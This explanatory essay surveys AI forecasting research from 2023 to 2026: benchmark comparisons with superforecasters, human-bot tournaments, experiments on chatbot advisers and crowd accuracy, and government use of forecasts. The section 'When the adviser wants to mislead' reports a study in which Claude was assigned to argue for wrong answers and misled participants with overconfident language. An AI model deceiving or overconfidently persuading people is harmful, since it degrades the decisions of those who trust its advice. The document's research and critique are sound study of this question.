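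The Forecasting Research Institute made its own announcement in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, could no longer be told apart from the superforecasters, and neither could entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's design resembles the Berkeley system of 2024 but uses much better models. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results.

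"Likely" is a fair word for this. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that an equally good system would trail by at least as much about two times in five. As with the silicon crowd, that doesn't prove a tie, and the human data is limited. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and those make up half of their overall score. Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted market score at −0.0220, ahead of the superforecasters' −0.0173, but both scores have wide margins of error. Combining those margins suggests that the true difference could range from about 0.03 in Cassi's favour to about 0.02 in the superforecasters'. A superforecaster lead of 0.02 would be as large as their lead over GPT-4.5 a year earlier.

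### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, thinks the announcement was overstated. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch points out that the superforecasters' predictions are two years old and were made on entirely different questions from the newer systems' predictions. He wants people and machines to answer the same questions at the same time with the same access to information, and says no AI company has accepted his invitation to do this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has as much at stake as the AI companies do.

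The benchmark addresses this with its difficulty adjustment, which is a reasonable approach. Dominus checked one way the adjustment could fail on market questions. Forecasters generally do better against the market when the market is unsure, so a set with many such questions could make whoever answered it look more skilled than they are. Allowing for this moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But the adjustment can't correct for changes in the markets. If prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, matching the superforecasters' old margin over the market is harder now, and the comparison understates the AI systems' skill. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

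Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Sports or climate statistics help a lot with these questions, which are not much like the political questions that the company's clients ask. Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the group stage that Karger and colleagues describe. Still, an average of only eight superforecasters answered each question, so a full team might have done better.

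In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster argues that with so many systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. That is a good reason for caution about Cassi's first place on market questions. The argument is less convincing for dataset questions, where 17 entries beat the human score, though their results aren't independent, since several came from the same developers and all faced similar questions.

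### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a contest closer to the one Hatch wants. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. The professionals have strong records and are forecasting now, though Hatch objects that they are not certified superforecasters.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a difference (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 1.25 in spring 2026. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead. A tournament that precise can rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025 but could easily miss a small one.

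Individually, people still did better. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Since the two teams nearly tied, pooling forecasts may have helped the bots more than the humans.

AI has done better in other contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first. Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the competing systems, but he calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

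### More models or better ones

FutureEval gives some reason to doubt Schoenegger's suggestion that larger ensembles were the natural next step after the silicon crowd. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as far behind as the best bots had been two years earlier. Teams of 30 or more all did worse than the top ten.

A bigger team also takes in weaker bots, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of size. Isolating it would require teams of different sizes drawn from bots of similar quality. But anyone enlarging an ensemble eventually has to add weaker forecasters, since there are only so many good ones. The silicon crowd had already had this problem, and it scored worse than GPT-4 alone. Averaging cancels errors only when they differ, so if all the bots have missed the same news story, adding more like them won't correct the forecast.

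Running a good system many times is more promising. Alur and colleagues found single runs so unstable that they considered averaging essential. An agent might miss a key fact or rely on the wrong base rate, but another run would often avoid the mistake. When the researchers asked a model to read all the forecasts and settle on a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average, so they told the supervisor to look for missing facts instead. Schoenegger's idea has therefore worked better for combining repeated forecasts from a strong system than for adding more models.

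### Forecasting as a test of capability

Schoenegger was drawn to forecasting in 2023 because no model can have memorised the future, and that advantage remains. Forecasting accuracy also correlates with other measures of ability. Karger and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had lower, and so better, Brier scores (r = −0.68). Bastani and colleagues go further and call forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence, because it requires research, causal reasoning and a feel for probability.

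But a model can get a high score without those skills. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had ranked first on the market questions largely by copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The benchmark also runs its own plain models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus calculates that they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than guessing 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

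People saw the prices too, and some superforecasters mention them in their explanations. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and after a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it is fair to judge them by these individual tests because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

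Another difficulty is that most scores now measure a whole system rather than the model alone. The software around a model, often called scaffolding, controls what it searches for, how many times it forecasts and how the result is adjusted. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only when the model is already among the best. Winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. The value of news also depends on how a system searches for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse in 2024 with articles from a fixed search (0.127, against 0.122 without them), whereas Alur and colleagues, whose agents choose their own searches, found that search was critical. Bugs affect results too, and one bot maker lost about $500 in prize money because of a single error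 on a rare type of question. A score can therefore rise because the model improved, the search tool improved or a developer fixed a bug.

The results also arrive slowly. A new entry joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, and its developer may have replaced it by then. When the ten-year questions are resolved, few people will still care how a 2024 model did on them. In practice, the benchmark measures forecasts over weeks and months, and strong results there may not carry over to longer horizons.

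No one knows how much better a forecaster could get. Bastani and colleagues calculate that the superforecasters, who scored 0.081, had covered 68% of the distance from always guessing 50% (0.25) to perfection (0), and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. But a score of zero would require certainty about events that may be partly random. If the best achievable score were 0.06, the superforecasters would have covered 89% of the possible distance and GPT-4.5 78%. Near such a limit, even a far more capable system would score only a little better. Alur and colleagues beat the market price by averaging it with their system's forecasts, so there is still some room to improve, at least on market questions. But about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which usually leaves little to gain.

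### Does accuracy show advanced reasoning?

The accuracy of the models Schoenegger tested in 2023 and 2024 isn't a sign of advanced reasoning, because a model can do modestly better than guessing by using background text and a rough idea of how often things happen. Schoenegger has taken accurate forecasts as a sign of such reasoning.

Karger and colleagues have more direct evidence about models of that period. Half of their original questions asked for the chances of pairs of events, such as both happening or only one. With these included, the best model scored 0.130. The researchers had not asked the superforecasters about the pairs, so they multiplied the superforecasters' separate probabilities, as if the events were unrelated. That crude method scored 0.076. The models could have done the same with their own forecasts, and their larger deficit on these questions suggests that they were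 not handling probabilities consistently.

The case is stronger for the systems of 2026. They beat most people, and Cassi at least seems to add something to the market price. But de Neufville, who a year earlier had doubted that language models could compete, attributes their success mainly to speed. An AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's. But he also thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it only when they lack time for a proper analysis.

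If he is right, a system could match superforecasters by reading more, even if it reasoned less well, and its forecasts would be just as useful. De Neufville finds better evidence of reasoning in mathematics, where language models have solved important open problems whose answers can't be looked up with a search engine or taken from a market price. To test reasoning through forecasting, researchers would have to give people and models the same documents and enough time to read them, and withhold the market price from both.

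## What happens when people and governments rely on AI forecasts?

Most people who ask an AI system for a forecast will treat the answer as advice and then decide for themselves. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online, gave each a chatbot, and asked them six forecasting questions. They dropped people who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot, which left 991.

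### Good and bad advisers

Participants had to forecast a number for each question, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December or what a dollar would cost in roubles at the end of the year. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, with a prompt that drew on Tetlock's advice to forecasters. The prompt's instructions were to start from base rates, weigh the arguments on both sides and give a range as well as a best estimate. Another group had the same model prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

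When the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for forecasts directly, the biased adviser was less accurate than the good one on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

To score the participants, the researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth and limited the most extreme values. They then divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors on that question, so that they could average errors across questions with different units, such as flights and roubles. A lower score means more accurate forecasts.

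| Chatbot | Mean individual error, all six questions | Same, without the hash-rate question | Error of the group's median, all six questions | Same, without the hash-rate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased adviser | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Control (no forecasts) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

On all six questions, people with either adviser had about a quarter less error than the control group. The difference between the two advisers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

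One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power on its network), had a large effect on that comparison. Some people seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which is a far smaller number. The biased adviser's users gave a median answer about 100,000 times as high as the others', and so came closer to the truth. Without this question, the good adviser's users did better than the biased adviser's (0.40 against 0.47, p = 0.024), and both groups still did better than the control group (0.67). Schoenegger and colleagues decided to try leaving the question out only after seeing the data, and they say the difference between the advisers needs replication.

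Surprisingly, even a biased adviser helped, most likely because many people had no idea how large the answers should be, and any informed number kept them from guessing wildly. On the number of commercial flights, the biased adviser's forecast was 46% too high, but its users' average error was only 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group. The control group's guesses varied so widely that an error of 46% was very small on the scale used.

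The study doesn't show whether AI help is better than none, because every participant had a chatbot. The researchers wanted all the groups to engage equally with the task, and they argued that the control group's model was no better than what people could already use for free. If chatting with a weak model distracted or misled people, the advisers would look more useful than they were, but the researchers think this is unlikely. The control model was also less capable than the advisers and gave no forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, therefore notes that the study does not isolate the cause of the improvement.

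The study's participants were ordinary people from a recruitment website, and the evidence on diversity among their forecasts was mixed. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) overstates the result, reporting a 23% improvement in "human superforecasting accuracy" with no loss of diversity.

### Better individuals, worse crowds

The researchers also worried that people with the same adviser would make the same mistakes, making the crowd's median less accurate. Without the hash-rate question, the median's error was 0.11 with the good adviser, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased adviser. The biased adviser nearly doubled the median's error compared with the control group, even though it made individuals more accurate on average.

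The same advice can have both effects. Wild guesses barely move a crowd's median, so the crowd gains little when an adviser prevents them. But if the adviser also pulls the sensible guesses in the wrong direction, the median moves that way too.

Schoenegger and colleagues present these figures as a test of each group's median forecast, but the steps they describe could also produce the median of the individual errors, which would show how a typical person did rather than how the crowd did. And with all six questions included, the biased adviser's group had the best score of the three, at 0.41. The researchers call themselves "largely agnostic" and reject only the idea that AI advice consistently harms the crowd. Five or six questions are too few to support a stronger conclusion, but the result without the hash-rate question is still a good reason to run a larger test.

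The general danger is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n people makes errors with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 people make forecasts with unrelated errors, the error of their average forecast has 1% of the variance of one person's error. If consulting the same model raises the correlation between their errors to 0.3, the figure is about 31%, and adding a million more people can't bring it below 30%. A government that asks ten departments for their views may in effect get one view if all ten consulted the same model.

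Mixing people and models can still help if they forecast separately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of two to 16 members. The models were more accurate individually, the humans were more varied, and mixed groups beat all-human and all-model groups.

### Does the human still add anything?

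In the second study of the silicon crowd paper, Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether human forecasts could improve a model's. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast the tournament's 31 questions, then gave them the human crowd's median and let them revise. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The further a model's first forecast was from the human median, the more the model changed it.

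But averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. The models had adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but they weighted the human median less well than a simple average did. The comparison also leaves out the human median on its own. The study used the later, more accurate medians, so the models may have improved just by moving towards a better forecast. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the best forecasts come from combining human intuition and machine precision. The study shows that human input improved the models' forecasts, but it doesn't show any benefit to the human forecasts.

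Schoenegger thought that any human contribution to forecasting might be temporary. He and his colleagues compared forecasting with chess. By their account, humans were stronger than machines at chess until 1994, could make a key difference as a machine's partner for the next ten years, and then fell far behind. Their experiment provides little evidence about which stage forecasting had reached, because they didn't compare people's accuracy with the AI adviser's on the same scale.

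Forecasting also differs from chess because forecasts can be averaged, so a weaker forecaster can help by making different mistakes. A chess player has to pick one move, and a weaker partner's suggestion is usually a worse one. If a machine's errors have typical size a, a human's have typical size b, and neither leans high or low overall, the best weighted average includes the human whenever the correlation between their errors is below a/b. For example, someone whose errors are twice as large as the machine's can still improve the average if the correlation is below 0.5. Finding the right weight is harder, and a plain average can easily give the human too much. People who read the machine's forecast first also tend to repeat its mistakes, which removes the reason for including them.

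The recent evidence is mixed. Alur and colleagues found in 2025 that averaging their system's forecasts with market prices beat the prices alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared predictions about new ventures with their outcomes, found "no evidence of complementarity". No pairing of a human with a model did better than the model alone, not even the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this study combined the forecasts afterwards, so it doesn't show what people and models could achieve by working together.

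*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot that included people without AI. Ming put 78 students and other adults from Berkeley into 26 teams of three, gave 14 of the teams a language model, and had everyone forecast live Polymarket questions. People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better). The four models alone averaged 0.055, and the market scored 0.035.

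Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. The nine who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine, who went back and forth with the model and questioned its reasoning, scored 0.038, better than any of the models alone.

These last nine are the best evidence that people can still improve on a model's forecasts, but the evidence is weak. Ming did not assign the styles, and the nine were also more curious and more intellectually humble than the rest, so they might have done well with any method. A fairer comparison counts everyone who had a model. They averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. On these numbers, most of the teams would have done better to submit the model's forecast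 unchanged.

Even that needs a larger study. Ming analysed people individually although they had worked in teams, and the scores within some teams were surprisingly close. She also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests a recording error. She calls the findings preliminary and plans to replicate the study.

### When the adviser wants to mislead

The biased adviser in Schoenegger's experiment was careless but not trying to deceive anyone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which lists Schoenegger among its eight equal first authors, tested advisers that sometimes did try to deceive people. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money, choosing between two answers to each question. The quiz mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some participants worked alone,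 while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader who was paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. These figures cover all three kinds of question, so they don't measure how easily Claude could mislead people about forecasts in particular.

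If the effects carried over, advice like Claude's would have to be right about 55% of the time to help people do better. That threshold may be too low for real forecasts, because the experiment assigned the lies at random. A real forecaster makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where people are least able to notice them.

People became more resistant to Claude's persuasion as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the humans and lost about one point with each question. Its persuasiveness fell most among people who had confidently rejected one of its false answers. People often know enough to catch a false answer on a quiz, but someone who asks about next year's election may have to wait for the result to find out that the answer was wrong.

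Claude may have been more persuasive partly because it used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often. That is worrying in a forecaster, because a forecast should state confidence accurately. But in a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than the humans overall, though it was better at misleading people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans across earlier studies.

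### What governments buy

There is little public evidence that governments base decisions on language models' probability forecasts. Most of the documented purchases are of other kinds of tools. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology*, reports a contract for AI that scans public information and provides "indications and warnings" on global events. An alert that troops are moving is useful, but it doesn't give a probability that anyone can later score against the outcome.

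Buyers who can't measure a forecaster's accuracy have to trust the seller's claims about it. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands on its ability* (2026) is an interview about an investigation by the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group. The title is a question and doesn't establish that the company misled anyone. A military command could test such claims itself by having the company record its forecasts in advance and comparing their accuracy with that of a simple baseline.

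Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to using AI forecasts. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's system how likely a new project was to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander found the agreement encouraging. The human's estimate is better support for the 7% figure than Preseen's, since the two AI systems may run on similar models and use the same websites.

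### If we do this, what follows?

Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if they adopt a policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A system's score on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how far a minister should trust its policy advice.

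Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander's example is an election. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the economy is already weak, and that voters elect the opposition 80% of the time when it is weak and 40% of the time when it is strong. Suppose also that, whoever wins, a recession follows the next year 60% of the time if the economy was weak and 10% of the time if it was strong. A correct forecast then gives a 33% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 16% if the government wins. The opposition seems to double the risk only because it wins more often when the economy is already weak.

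The solution is to compare the two results separately for each state of the economy, which gives 60% against 60% in one and 10% against 10% in the other. A real policy question has many such conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. An AI system could forecast them all, which no human team would do. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

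Testing these forecasts is hard because a government can't both adopt a policy and reject it. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This should show whether a system can distinguish causes from associations, though the real world is much more complicated than a game.

The same problem makes it hard to hold an adviser accountable. If a model predicts disaster under plan A and the government chooses plan B, nobody will know whether the model was right about plan A. A biased model could steer a government away from a policy without making a forecast that turned out wrong. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, lists trust and accountability in high-stakes uses among the subjects that still need research.

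### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Suppose a trusted system gives a bank a 10% chance of failing. Depositors stay calm, and 10% may be right. If the system had forecast 80%, depositors might have rushed to withdraw their money and made 80% right. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a Brier score can't be used to decide which one the system should publish. A warning can also make itself less accurate. If it leads a government to prevent a war, the forecaster gets a worse score even though the warning helped.

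In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) worries about forecasting systems controlled by very powerful companies. He cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there.

Harford's other objection would apply even to an honest and accurate system. He thinks much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it, and that people who leave it to AI lose that value, just as a student who has a chatbot write an essay misses the chance to think the subject through. Planning for several possible futures brings experts and decision-makers together to discuss what they would do. He also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

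Some governments still work this way. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers a set of possible futures to plan around. Officials can still hold scenario exercises when AI forecasts are easy to get, and the forecasts could give them better material to argue about. But easy forecasts also make the exercises easier to skip, and Ming's results suggest that many people with a model will simply accept its answer.

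Alexander worries instead that governments will ignore good forecasts. In his July post on Astral Codex Ten, he points out that politicians already adopt policies that hardly any honest expert supports, and he doubts that one more expert will change this just because it is a machine. He hopes that a long run of good predictions might slowly earn the public's trust.

His own reaction shows how hard that could be. He asked two AI forecasters how likely a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI was, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. His movement has put a lot of money and energy into this cause. He decided that the question was too unusual for the forecasters and carried on. He has some grounds for this. There is little evidence on how AI systems handle long-term questions, and Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the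 summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. But an official could use the same excuse to ignore almost any forecast about a major policy, and it will take years to collect enough scored long-term forecasts to show when the excuse is justified.
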